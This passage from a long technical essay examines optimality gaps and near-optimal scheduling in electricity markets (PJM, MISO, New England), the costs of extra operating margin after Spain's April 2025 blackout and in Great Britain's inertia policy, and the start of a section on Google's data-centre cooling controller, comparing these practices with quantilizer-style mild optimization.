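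The optimality gap is the percentage difference between the cost of that best schedule and the lowest bound still open. If the schedule costs $10.01 million and the bound is $10 million, the gap is 0.1%. The operator sets a gap at which the solver may stop, and a time limit in case it doesn't reach that gap.

### Gaps, time limits and savings

PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale market in a large part of the eastern United States, adopted mixed-integer programming in 2004. This method schedules all the plants together and treats the on/off choices as whole numbers. PJM's previous software used Lagrangian relaxation, which temporarily drops the constraints that link the plants, such as total demand, and adds penalties for violating them, so that each plant can be scheduled separately. The algorithm adjusts the penalties until the separate choices nearly add up to a workable schedule,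 and a repair step fixes the rest.

*A Mixed Integer Programming Solution for Market Clearing and Reliability Analysis* (Streiffert, Philbrick and Ott, 2005) describes the change and cites PJM's forecast that the new software would save customers $56 million. *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment* (Eldridge and O'Neill, 2018) gives a later PJM figure of $90 million a year in production cost savings.

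A smaller optimality gap probably accounts for only part of that. When Streiffert and his co-authors ran both methods on a day-ahead case with 885 generators, the results were within about 0.02% of each other. On a harder seven-day reliability study, the older method produced a schedule costing $119 million and the new one found a schedule costing $99.9 million, though they note that the results are usually much closer. The new method also made it easier to describe the grid accurately, because a new constraint took only a few extra lines in the model, while the old software often needed a new algorithm.

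California's grid operator estimated that mixed-integer programming saved $27 million a year, and that reducing the gap tolerance after April 2010 saved another $25 million, according to the US energy regulator, FERC (2011).

Streiffert and colleagues considered an optimality gap of 0.1% acceptable in PJM's day-ahead market and 0.5% in the later reliability study. They thought that schedules even 1% from the optimum would not pass review, because the companies that own the plants check the results. In their tests, they stopped the solver after 600 seconds on the 885-generator case and 1,800 seconds on the seven-day case.

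MISO, the operator for 15 central US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, used similar settings a decade later. *Day-ahead Market Clearing Software Performance Improvement* (Chen, Casto and colleagues, 2015) gives a time limit of 1,200 seconds and a gap of at most 0.1% for a market with 1,401 generating units. Without the limits on transmission lines, the solver needed only about 100 seconds. A small percentage of cases ran out of time with a large gap, mainly when many line limits coincided with many purely financial bids. Slides that FERC (2020) published give the same time limit and gap for each of two or three runs a day.

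The time limit matters most on difficult days. *Performance Impact of Multi Schedule Model on Market Clearing Engine* (Patel, 2023) reports that PJM's commitment run takes about ten times as long in emergency conditions as on a normal day, though it still fits into the two and a half hours available for clearing the market. According to PJM's *Day Ahead Market Clearing Process* (2023), this run is only the first step and models the major transfer limits. A second program then applies all the constraints and calculates outputs and prices.

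### What a tenth of a percent costs

The cheapest schedule in the New England model costs $8,074,003 for the day. If every day were like that one, the annual production cost would be $2.95 billion.

PJM is much larger, but the amounts it publishes are mostly payments, which exceed what the power cost to produce. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) gives an average hourly load, including exports, of 98,613 MWh and an average price of $50.73 per MWh. Over a year, that comes to about $43.8 billion in energy payments. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, found that such payments were 1.76 times the production cost in their PJM test cases. Dividing by 1.76 gives a production cost of roughly $25 billion, but this is a rough estimate because the test cases used data from two days in 2009.

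| Excess over the cheapest schedule | New England model, per year | PJM in 2025, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.9 million | $25 million |
| 1% | $29 million | $250 million |

These are upper limits, because a solver that stops at a 0.1% gap may already have found the best schedule. Spread over all of PJM's load, 0.1% is about 3 cents per MWh and 1% is about 29 cents. A household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay 29 cents or $2.90 more per year if the whole cost reached its bill. No customer would notice this, but the total would easily pay for better software and the people who run it.

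Errors in the model can be larger than the optimality gap. To save time, Streiffert and his co-authors grouped the hours in the later days of a seven-day study into longer blocks. Using 90 periods instead of 168 changed the reported cost by 0.03% and cut the run time from 1,348 seconds to 307. With 55 periods, the reported cost fell by 0.8%, to $99.1 million. That saving could not have been real, because the hourly run had stopped within 0.5% of the optimum at $99.9 million, so no hourly schedule could cost less than about $99.4 million. The coarser model had left out some of the costs or constraints.

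### Equal costs and unequal payments

A utility that owns all its plants loses very little by using a schedule that costs 0.1% more than the cheapest one. In a market, the plants belong to different companies, and the choice of schedule affects which of them make money.

Sioshansi and colleagues first used Lagrangian relaxation to produce eleven schedules, which cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more than the cheapest schedule. Total payments to generators varied by less than 1%, but payments to individual plants varied far more. One plant received between $0 and $14,486 for the day, depending on the schedule, though much of this only covered its own costs. In each of the eleven schedules, at least one generator's surplus (its payments minus its stated costs) differed by more than $23,000 from its surplus in the cheapest schedule.

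Branch and bound got much closer to the optimum, but some of the differences remained. The first schedule it found cost $398 (0.005%) more than the cheapest, but its price for one hour was $114.95 per MWh instead of $59.72. Two generators with identical submitted costs and constraints ran identically in the cheapest schedule but differently in every intermediate one.

US operators reduce such differences with make-whole payments, which top up a plant's income when the market price doesn't cover its stated costs. PJM counts these payments as part of uplift, which totaled $765 million in 2025, or just under 1% of everything PJM billed. Make-whole payments removed nearly all the differences in surplus in the simplified New England model, but not in a fuller version with network limits, demand bids and several kinds of reserve. In that version, the solver passed through 38 schedules on its way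 to the best one. The table shows five of those schedules.

| Schedule | Gap to the best | Largest change in any generator's surplus, $/MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2% | 3.07 |
| 17th | 0.13% | 0.32 |
| 20th | 0.06% | 5.61 |
| 22nd | 0.03% | 4.41 |
| 37th | 0.0001% | 0.11 |

An operator that cuts its optimality gap from 0.13% to 0.06% saves money overall, but can move some generator's payment further from the proper amount. The largest change in any generator's payment becomes reliably small only very close to the optimum, which operators rarely have time to reach.

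Eldridge and O'Neill repeated the exercise on a case the size of PJM, without transmission limits or reserves. Among the first 50 schedules, the transfer of money between consumers and generators averaged 4.5% of the system's cost and reached 18% in the worst case. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs later found a smaller effect using different test cases and a different measure. In 71 schedules from four PJM cases, all within 0.1% of the optimum, the combined changes in generators' profits and consumers' costs averaged 0.80% of the system's cost, still at least eight times their gap from the optimum.

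The pricing rule causes most of this redistribution. Under the standard rule, the operator fixes the on/off decisions of its chosen schedule, then calculates the price, so a different schedule can produce a different price. Under the alternative that Eldridge and colleagues recommend studying, the price calculation allows every plant to be partly on, so the price is the same whichever schedule the operator picked. In the PJM cases, this reduced the average redistribution from 0.80% to 0.01% of cost.

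### Drawing lots among schedules

A fixed choice among near-optimal schedules can be less fair than a random one, though a random choice might also look unfair to a company that loses by it. Eldridge and O'Neill point out that a solver is deterministic, so it tends to produce the same winners and losers on similar days, and the transfers don't cancel out over time.

Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs give an example with five identical generators, of which the grid needs four. Each can produce 25 MWh at $15 per MWh, so the total cost is the same whichever one is left out. Under the standard pricing rule, a more expensive plant sets the price at $25 per MWh, so each of the four chosen generators makes a $250 profit and the fifth makes nothing.

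Suppose the same situation occurs on 100 days. If the solver always leaves out the same generator, four owners earn $25,000 each and one earns nothing. If the operator instead draws lots each day, the total cost is the same but the result is much fairer, because every owner expects $20,000, with a standard deviation of $1,000.

Drawing lots among real schedules is harder, because the operator first needs a list of candidates. In the four PJM cases, the solver found 15 to 23 schedules within 0.1% of the optimum in at most 1,000 seconds per case. Many others must exist. A plant missing from this list would have no chance in the draw, even if it appears in equally cheap schedules that the solver didn't find. The draw would also pass the variation in prices on to consumers, who gain nothing from a fair lottery among generators.

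Companies might also distrust the result. According to Chen and colleagues, MISO's staff spend a long time examining plants whose schedule does not match the prices, because the owners may dispute it. Some mismatches come from the gap itself. A solver may leave out a small wind farm that offers its power for nothing, because including it would lower the total cost by less than the tolerance. The staff can correct such errors with a further calculation. If the schedule came from a lottery, an owner could not easily tell bad luck from a mistake or favouritism. The operator could address this by publishing the list before the draw and using a public source of random numbers, although the list would contain commercially sensitive information.

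Changing the pricing rule would address the problem more directly. At a price of $15, all five generators in the example earn nothing whether they run or not, so none has a reason to care about the draw. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs also calculate that the standard price encourages owners in the example to bid strategically, which raises the expected cost by 1.4%, more than any of the gaps that operators allow. But a lower price gives the five owners nothing towards the cost of building their plants, and the researchers acknowledge that no pricing rule does best on every criterion.

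### Why stopping early gives no protection

Stopping at a 0.1% gap does not make a solver's search mild, because the gap describes only how much the solver has proved.

In the seven-day PJM study, for example, the solver found its third schedule with a gap of 0.44%. It found no better schedule before the time limit, but its lower bound rose, which reduced the gap to 0.34%. The schedule was the same at both gaps, so any hidden harm it would have done was also the same.

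A solver also has no base distribution, so it doesn't limit the probability of a harmful schedule the way a quantilizer does. Suppose a hidden flaw, such as heavy wear on one plant, makes a schedule look 0.5% cheaper than any sound schedule. With a gap of 0.1%, the solver has to return a flawed schedule, because no sound one is that close to the optimum. With a gap of 1%, it might return a sound one, but nothing makes that likely.

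Some practices start the solver near a familiar schedule. A second set of slides from FERC (2020) describes several solvers running side by side, some starting from a repaired version of the previous day's schedule. The operator takes the first result to reach the tolerance, or the best one when time runs out. This saves time, but the solver can still move as far from the previous day's schedule as is needed to reduce costs.

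The eleven New England schedules from Lagrangian relaxation give a rough estimate of a real quantilizer's cost. Suppose the base distribution picks each with equal probability. The eleven average 1.27% above the cheapest schedule. A draw from the best three averages 0.60% above it, and its expected hidden harm is at most 11/3, or about 3.7, times that of the base. In PJM, an excess of 0.60% would cost about $150 million a year, six times the maximum cost of a 0.1% gap. To be worthwhile, the draw would have to prevent about $1.5 billion in hidden damage every ten years.

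The estimate comes from one day, one simplified model and an algorithm that its authors had not finely tuned. The eleven schedules also came from a cost-minimizing program, and nobody ran them on a grid. A better base would be schedules that operators had used on similar days, provided they still met today's demand and limits. These might lie closer to the optimum, which would make the draw cheaper.

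Avoidable damage of $1.5 billion seems unlikely at this stage, because later steps catch many bad schedules. Separate programs check whether the network can withstand the failure of individual lines and plants, and operators have reserves and can change the plan during the day. Operators can also add known hazards to the model as constraints. Chen and colleagues describe areas of MISO's grid where staff chose plants by hand to keep the voltage stable, using tables of the combinations required at each level of demand. They converted these rules into constraints for the solver, much as UPS turned its drivers' habits into penalties. Once a rule is in the model, the operator gives up only the savings from schedules that would break it.

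### Faster schedulers

A faster solver is useful in this market even if its schedules are no better, because it leaves time for more runs and checks. PJM has been replacing its day-ahead software. Fernandez (2025), in *Next Generation Energy Markets Update*, reported that the new system had run in parallel with the old one since June 2025 and was seven to ten minutes faster. Its schedules and prices were very consistent with the old system's, and PJM planned to switch over in mid-October 2025.

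Other methods save time by skipping the search. One solves only the easy version of the problem, in which plants can be partly on, and then rounds each plant to on or off. Another trains a neural network on past cases to predict the schedule. Networks can also predict the solution to the optimal power flow problem, which is to set the output of each running plant at the lowest total cost without overloading any line.

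A small average cost gap is weak evidence that such a method is safe. A solver works with the constraints directly, so any schedule it accepts meets them according to the model. Predictions may be within 0.1% of the lowest cost on average and still overload a line in a few cases. Suppose a neural network makes one prediction for each hour of the year and has passed 10,000 tests without a violation. Its true violation rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or between two and three violations a year. The tests would also have to include enough emergency days, for which past data are scarce and on which a violation does the most damage.

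An operator can deal with this by checking each prediction against the limits and using an ordinary solver for the cases that fail. The prediction then affects cost and speed, while the check enforces the limits. This saves less time if the failures are concentrated on the days when the solver is slowest.

A learned scheduler is also no milder an optimizer than the solver whose schedules it was trained on. If it is trained on the solver's cheapest schedules, it learns to reproduce any hidden flaws that made them cheap.

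### Planning new plants

Planners use similar mathematics to decide which plants, lines and stores to build over decades. Here they often look for near-optimal solutions on purpose. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility in the net-zero transition* (2023) defines the near-optimal space as all the designs x that meet the constraints and cost at most a share ε more than the cheapest:

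```
A·x ≤ b     and     c·x ≤ (1 + ε) · c*
```

Here, c·x is the cost of a design and c* is the lowest possible cost. With ε = 2%, the space contains every workable design that costs at most 2% more than the cheapest.

That space can contain very different designs when the alternatives are close in cost. Suppose a country needs 100 million MWh a year, and wind power costs £50 per MWh and solar £51, with storage included. The cheapest plan uses only wind and costs £5 billion a year. Spending 1% more, or £50 million, would move half the supply to solar, and spending 2% more would move all of it. If solar cost £60 instead, spending 1% more would move only 5% of the supply.

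Neumann and Brown apply this idea to a model of a renewable power system in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019; journal version 2021). Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger look beyond electricity to Europe's whole energy system in *Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels* (2022). A planner can use studies like these to find a design with fewer new power lines, or with fewer wind farms in places where residents object to them. The objective includes neither benefit, so exact optimization would sacrifice both to save a fraction of a percent.

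*Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) describes a way to map the whole space of near-optimal designs by finding its boundaries and then sampling from inside it. Planners more commonly use sensitivity analysis, in which they change the assumed costs and find the cheapest design each time. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility in the net-zero transition* points out that designs found through sensitivity analysis may not be near-optimal under the original costs and may not represent the whole range of near-optimal designs.

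The samples are meant for people to compare. A planner who built one at random would use up most of the permitted extra cost. If a model has ten capacities to choose and its near-optimal region is a pyramid with the cheapest design at the tip, a uniform draw costs more than the optimum by 10/11 of ε on average, because nearly all of the volume lies far from the tip. The draw would also lack a quantilizer's protection against harm, because a uniform distribution over every design the model allows is not a trusted base.

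An extra 1% in cost matters just as much in planning as in daily scheduling if the cost estimates are right. But a day-ahead operator compares offers that plant owners have submitted for the next day, whereas a planner compares forecasts that may be wrong by much more than 1%. Suppose two designs have estimated costs of 100 and 101, each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5, and nothing else is known about them. The design with the lower estimate is then actually cheaper only about 56% of the time. In practice, many errors, such as a wrong forecast of interest rates, affect both designs, which makes the comparison more reliable than in this example. Even so, errors in its favour probably account for some of the apparent saving from the design with the lowest estimate.

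Planners also have years to discuss a design with the people who will live near it, while a day-ahead operator has a few hours. If residents object to a proposed power line because of drawbacks the model left out, the planner can choose another near-optimal design before anything is built.

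## Running a grid with extra margin in Spain and Great Britain

Official figures from Spain and Great Britain show what it costs to run a grid further from its limits than the cheapest schedule would. Each country's operator sets a stricter requirement, such as a larger number of running power stations, and then looks for the cheapest way to meet it. A quantilizer would instead draw schedules at random. The figures therefore measure the cost of the main alternative to a quantilizer, not of a quantilizer itself. To beat that alternative, a quantilizer would have to offer the same protection for less money.

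Spain added margin after a blackout, while Great Britain has been removing margin in steps, first calculating what each step would save and how much risk it would add.

### The voltage collapse of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal shut down, cutting power to more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine. Digital Substation reports that the outage cut off all the power the two countries were using, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, and that restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. The account below follows the panel's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

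The failure began with voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines. If it rises too high, generators disconnect automatically to prevent damage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it, as can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high.

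Spain's voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30 that morning. Power flows later began to oscillate, and the Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations with measures from an agreed protocol. These measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Staff had disconnected some shunt reactors while the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. They switched the reactors by hand, which took time, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

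The generators did not make up for this. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose further. Conventional plants had to meet a reactive power target at least 75% of the time, but some did not, and they paid no penalty. The rules also didn't specify how these plants should respond to sudden changes. The collapse itself took less than half a minute.

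| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

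The first three losses came to 2,010 MW, or about 8% of Spain's demand. Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more plants disconnected. An automatic scheme then cut off customers to match demand to supply, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, because reducing the load on the lines tends to raise the voltage.

The panel also criticized the small margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators disconnect. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV on occasion, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. According to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, Spanish generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. Spain's margin was therefore at most 5 kV, or about 1%, whereas Portugal's limit would have left 15 to 20 kV. A verifier using the 435 kV limit would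 have approved a grid that was close to a cascading failure.

### What the parties dispute

The panel found no single cause and said it was not assigning liability. Redeia (2026), the parent company of the Spanish operator Red Eléctrica, nevertheless claims the panel confirmed that Red Eléctrica did not fail. That goes further than the panel did, since the panel listed the manually operated reactors among the contributing factors.

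The main disagreement is about whether enough conventional plants were running. Soon after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that it had scheduled enough plants, but that some of them had failed to provide the voltage control the rules required. Chris Roslowe of the energy think tank Ember puts more weight on the number of plants. In PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*, he says the panel's work confirmed the Spanish government's finding that relatively few thermal plants were connected to control the voltage. Both could be right, because a small number of plants may be enough if they all perform as required, but leaves no reserve if some don't.

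Two other explanations have less support. Red Eléctrica says the blackout was not caused by a shortage of inertia, which slows changes in frequency, because the grid had more of it that day than ENTSO-E recommends. Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, rejects the claim that renewable energy was to blame and points to voltage control instead, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Modern Power Systems notes that the factual report did not yet have an explanation for two of the early trips, one of which happened at a measured 435.4 kV.

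Cost-driven scheduling probably contributed, but only indirectly. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* describes how plentiful renewable power lowered day-ahead prices that morning and Spain's exports reached 5 GW. At such times, a market that accepts the cheapest offers leaves out gas plants and the voltage control they could have supplied. The energy price doesn't include that service. Red Eléctrica later adds the plants that the grid needs for security, in a step known as technical restrictions.

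The panel's list of causes does not include a decision to save money by adding too few plants. More plants might also have helped less than expected, because the conventional plants already running controlled the voltage poorly. So the market left the grid dependent on a few plants, and defects in voltage control then led to the blackout.

### What reinforced operation costs

After the blackout, Red Eléctrica began what it calls reinforced operation, keeping more conventional plants available to control voltage. Ara's *Red Eléctrica estimates the cost of reinforcing the electrical system* (2025) reports that this involved more than twenty gas-fired plants and that the operator estimated the cost at €317 million through mid-October 2025. That is about €1.9 million a day, or roughly €680 million a year at the same rate.

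The total cost of technical restrictions is much higher, and it was rising long before the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2026) gives €724 million for 2021, €2,057 million for 2024 and €3,347 million for 2025. If reinforced operation cost €1.9 million a day until the end of 2025, it cost about €460 million in all, which is 14% of the 2025 total and just over a third of the increase on 2024. This agrees with Red Eléctrica's statement that reinforced operation was only a minor part of the total.

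Red Eléctrica attributes much of the expense to the generators, which are paid whatever they bid. In 2025, they received €165 per MWh for this energy, two and a half times the average market price of €65.26. But higher bids explain little of the increase over 2024, because the amount of energy rose by 47% and its total cost by 63%, which means the average price per MWh rose by only about 11%. Prices this far above the market may include a good deal of profit, in which case customers pay more for the precaution than it costs to provide.

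The consultancy PwC estimates that reinforced operation added about €3 a month to a typical household's bill between May and November 2025. Over a year, that would be about 16% of what the household's electricity costs at the average wholesale price, including taxes. The share of the full bill would be smaller, because the bill also includes network and retailer charges.

PwC's figure looks high next to Red Eléctrica's. If Spain's average demand were the 25,638 MW it lost in the blackout, the country would use about 225 million MWh a year. Spreading €680 million over that gives €3 per MWh, or about €10 a year for a household that uses 3.4 MWh, compared with PwC's €36. PwC may attribute more of the general rise in restrictions to the new regime. Some retailers had to absorb the increase until they could renew their contracts, so households may not have paid all of it at once.

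Comparing this cost with the blackout's damage requires assuming a value for lost electricity. If Spain had lost all its demand for 16 hours and Portugal for 12, about 480,000 MWh would not have been delivered. Because supply came back gradually, the loss assumed here is half that, or 240,000 MWh. At an assumed €10,000 per MWh, the damage would be €2.4 billion, and reinforced operation would have to prevent such a blackout about once every three and a half years to pay for itself. At €50,000 per MWh, preventing one every 18 years would be enough.

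Europe had gone more than 20 years without such a severe blackout, so the first of these rates seems implausible as a long-run estimate for Spain alone. But the risk was presumably much higher than usual just after the collapse, when the plants still had the same settings and nobody fully understood the causes. Running the extra plants is therefore easier to justify as a temporary measure than as a permanent one.

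Spain's measures were meant to be temporary but have persisted. According to the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), Spain's official gazette, Red Eléctrica asked in December 2025 for a fourth extension of a related set of urgent changes to its operating procedures. Redeia says reinforced operation will continue until the approved remedies are in place and it is more certain that plants will follow the rules. The consultancy EY reports that the European Commission has recommended that Spain reduce its use of gas plants for this purpose.

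The remedies address the missing voltage control directly. A revised procedure pays renewable plants to adjust their reactive power when the operator sends them a voltage target. By July 2026, plants totaling 26 GW were providing voltage control this way, including 11 GW of renewables, cogeneration and waste plants. However, only 17% of Spain's generating plants had qualified. Red Eléctrica also expects new grid equipment to reduce the cost of restrictions by around 15%. At the 2025 level, that would save about €500 million a year, nearly three quarters of the cost of reinforced operation at the rate above.

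### How Great Britain sets its inertia minimum

A conventional power station contains a heavy turbine and generator that spin in step with the grid's frequency, which is 50 Hz in Great Britain. When another station fails, these machines give up some of their stored energy and slow down, so the frequency falls. The frequency falls more slowly if the machines hold more energy. This stored energy is the system's inertia, and engineers measure it in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s). Wind farms, solar panels and batteries usually provide little of it.

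The initial rate of fall follows from a standard equation:

```
fall in Hz per second = 50 × power lost in GW
                        ─────────────────────────────
                        2 × remaining inertia in GVA.s
```

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid, wants to keep this rate within 0.5 Hz per second. A faster fall can trigger protective relays that disconnect small generators too. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) bases the minimum inertia on the largest single loss expected in future, 1,800 MW. By the formula, the grid needs 90 GVA.s after that loss. The failed unit would take about 12 GVA.s with it, so the grid needs 102 GVA.s beforehand.

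Until 2024, the minimum inertia was 140 GVA.s. At that level, the same loss would make the frequency fall by 0.35 Hz per second, and at 120 GVA.s it would fall by 0.42 Hz per second. A minimum of 102 GVA.s therefore leaves no margin below the limit of 0.5 Hz per second once a loss of 1,800 MW becomes possible.

NESO's other main tool is Dynamic Containment, a service that pays battery operators to deliver power within about a second of a fall in frequency. Inertia gives the batteries time to start making up for the missing power.

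NESO's predecessor began the Frequency Risk and Control Report after a power cut on 9 August 2019 affected over a million customers. The report compares the cost of different precautions with the risk each would leave. NESO first calculates the largest loss of generation that the planned inertia and batteries could contain. It then considers possible losses, from one power station failing to several failing at once, and adds up the probabilities of those that exceed this limit. Ofgem, the energy regulator, decides whether to approve the resulting policy.

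The most important thresholds are 49.2 Hz, a serious fall in frequency, and 48.8 Hz, at which automatic equipment starts to cut off customers. A fall to 48.8 Hz is not a national blackout, since cutting off some customers is meant to save the rest of the system. The 2025 report gives these estimates:

| Minimum inertia (GVA.s) | Yearly cost of frequency control | Fall below 49.2 Hz | Fall below 48.8 Hz |
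|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | £524 million | once in 7.40 years | once in 26.09 years |
| 120 | £266 million | once in 7.28 years | once in 25.89 years |
| 110 | £198 million | once in 7.25 years | once in 25.83 years |
| 102 | £170 million | once in 7.24 years | once in 25.83 years |

NESO lowered the minimum inertia to 130 GVA.s in February 2024 and to 120 in June. It had planned to start earlier, but unexplained oscillations in the summer of 2023 delayed the change. The lower minimum saves money because NESO pays fewer power stations to run solely for their inertia. NESO calculated that the savings had passed £200 million by January 2025, and it expects to save another £96 million a year with a minimum of 102 GVA.s.

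The risk barely changes because NESO buys enough extra battery response to replace the lost inertia. It estimates that the further cut to 102 GVA.s would add only about £22,000 a year to the cost of this response. It also proposed to hold 200 MW more batteries than its basic rule requires, for £3.23 million a year. In its model, these extra batteries mean that the grid's frequency falls below 49.2 Hz once in 23 years instead of once in 7.

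### The break-even sum

Let K be the yearly cost of a precaution and D the damage a blackout would do. The precaution pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of a blackout by at least K/D. Keeping the minimum at 120 GVA.s instead of 102 costs £96 million a year. If a national blackout would do £10 billion of damage (an assumption, because the report gives no such figure), then:

```
break-even reduction = K/D
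                     = £96 million / £10 billion
                     = 0.96 percentage points a year
```

To justify its cost, the extra inertia would have to prevent about one blackout a century. In NESO's model, it lowers the yearly probability of grid frequency falling below 48.8 Hz from 1 in 25.83 to 1 in 25.89, or by about 0.009 percentage points. Even if every such fall led to a national blackout, that reduction would be roughly a hundred times too small. The extra inertia costs about £1 trillion for each fall below 48.8 Hz that it prevents.

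The 200 MW of extra batteries do far better. For £3.23 million, they reduce the yearly probability of a fall below 48.8 Hz from 1/25.83 to about 1/30, roughly 0.5 percentage points. That is about £600 million per event prevented, which may still be expensive if the only damage is a few hours without power for some customers, but the batteries also prevent many smaller falls in frequency.

The case for lowering the minimum therefore depends on the model, whose inputs have changed a good deal. In the previous edition, NESO assumed that large simultaneous failures happened once in 20 years. After reviewing events between 2019 and 2024, it changed this to once in 1.3 years. The estimated risk of a fall below 49.2 Hz rose from once in 27 years to once in 7.3 years, even though NESO ran the grid the same way. But such corrections raise the risk at every level of inertia, so they hardly affect the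 benefit of having 120 GVA.s instead of 102.

A cause of failure missing from the model would matter more. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) explains that the model treats Great Britain as a single point with one frequency, so it can't represent a local shortage of inertia. It also doesn't model the kind of voltage collapse that happened in Spain. Some companies that responded to NESO's consultation asked for more work on regional inertia and on oscillations. NESO replied that these questions were outside the report's scope and that it was studying them elsewhere. NESO found no link between low inertia and several oscillations in Scotland in 2024, although one occurred when inertia was 125.6 GVA.s, close to the minimum.

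The £96 million saving would come with a less stable grid if the machines that NESO no longer pays for also helped to steady the voltage or damp oscillations. NESO already runs some machines specifically to manage voltage, which reduces this risk but does not rule it out.

Several of the model's assumptions are cautious. NESO assumes that the frequency is already 0.15 Hz away from 50 Hz when a failure occurs, and that batteries respond as slowly as their contracts allow, though they are usually faster. It also assumes that the largest simultaneous failures happen once in 30 years, although its data suggest once in 272. The model also did well when checked against real events. When three generating units failed almost together on 14 March 2025, with a combined loss of about 1.8 GW, the simulated frequency closely matched the recorded one. These precautions and checks make the frequency estimates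 more credible, but they don't protect against a voltage problem.

### The regulator's doubts

Ofgem did not accept the proposal at first and commissioned a review from Keith Bell, an engineering professor at the University of Strathclyde. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO’s frequency containment provisions*, judged that NESO had mostly considered a reasonable set of factors, but that its evidence was "not presented sufficiently clearly to give stakeholders confidence" in the level of risk. Bell also wanted NESO to learn from the Spanish collapse and to study how low voltage can cause changes in frequency.

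Ofgem, the regulator, also confused the figures at first. Its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) put the risk of a fall below 49.2 Hz under the existing minimum at once in 23 years, which is NESO's estimate for the new policy with the extra batteries. Ofgem's later letter of the same title (2026) corrected this to once in 7.3 years.

Ofgem approved the policy on 28 May 2026, after NESO supplied more evidence and a slower plan. The minimum is to fall to 110 GVA.s for at least ten weeks, and then to 102 GVA.s for at least another ten. To pass each stage, NESO has to observe at least one major frequency event at low inertia and look for unexpected behaviour. If problems appear, it can extend a stage or go back to the previous minimum.

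This kind of monitoring costs much less than permanent margin. Waiting ten weeks at 110 GVA.s forgoes about £5 million in savings, if the £28 million a year from the last step is spread evenly. A trial that short is likely to reveal a recurring oscillation but very unlikely to include an event that happens once in 25 years. The review may have cost customers more, up to £96 million in missed savings during the year or so between NESO's submission and Ofgem's approval.

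### Whether weakened selection would have helped

Spain's grid needed more margin on voltage. According to Red Eléctrica, it already had more than enough inertia when the voltage went out of control. Paying for more inertia might have brought extra machines onto the grid, but it would have been an indirect and expensive way to control the voltage.

A quantilizer probably wouldn't have helped much either, even though it doesn't need a list of dangers. It would have drawn from the cheaper schedules that operators had used on similar sunny days. Those schedules relied on the same wind and solar plants with fixed reactive power and the same generators that could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, and choosing a different schedule would not have changed the generators' protection settings.

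Suppose that four out of five schedules in the base had too few plants able to control the voltage, and that any of these would lead to the same damage H in the wrong conditions. The base's expected hidden cost c in those conditions is then 80% of H. A quantilizer's guarantee is useful only when q exceeds c/H, so the quantilizer would have to draw from more than the cheapest 80% of schedules. Drawing from the cheapest tenth might make the damage more likely, because schedules with fewer gas plants tend to be cheaper on sunny days. Reinforced operation requires the extra plants every day.

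A base drawn from earlier years, when conventional plants ran more often, would have offered better protection and might have preserved voltage control that nobody had thought to require. That possibility is the strongest argument for mild optimization in this case. But Spain would have had to pay for the old mix of plants for years before the blackout, including plants that added nothing to safety. The protection would also have been unreliable, because some conventional plants were not controlling voltage properly.

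In Great Britain, the grid operator's software already quantifies the danger, so NESO can limit its payments for inertia to the hours when the market supplies too little. A quantilizer would accept a more expensive schedule in every hour and might still select one with too little inertia. It would therefore need the minimum inertia requirement as well, which would add the cost of the margin to its own. It also couldn't have found the cheapest protection, which is extra batteries, because they are bought in a separate auction and a quantilizer would only select among schedules for the existing power stations.

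## Cooling and job scheduling in Google's data centres

Google deliberately gave up some energy savings when it first let an AI system control the cooling of its data centres. Google pays for its own electricity and would lose business if its servers overheated, so it bears most of the cost of having too much or too little margin. Grid operators in Spain and Great Britain, by contrast, can pass the cost of extra margin on to customers. For the software that assigns computing jobs to machines, Google instead searched hard for a better rule, then read and tested the rule before using it.

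### The cooling controller

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data centre staff. DeepMind said the system cut the cooling bill by 40%. The staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the engineers let a new version control the cooling directly.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the new controller. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. Among the combinations that satisfy safety limits set by the data centre's operators, the controller picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. A local control system checks the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them.

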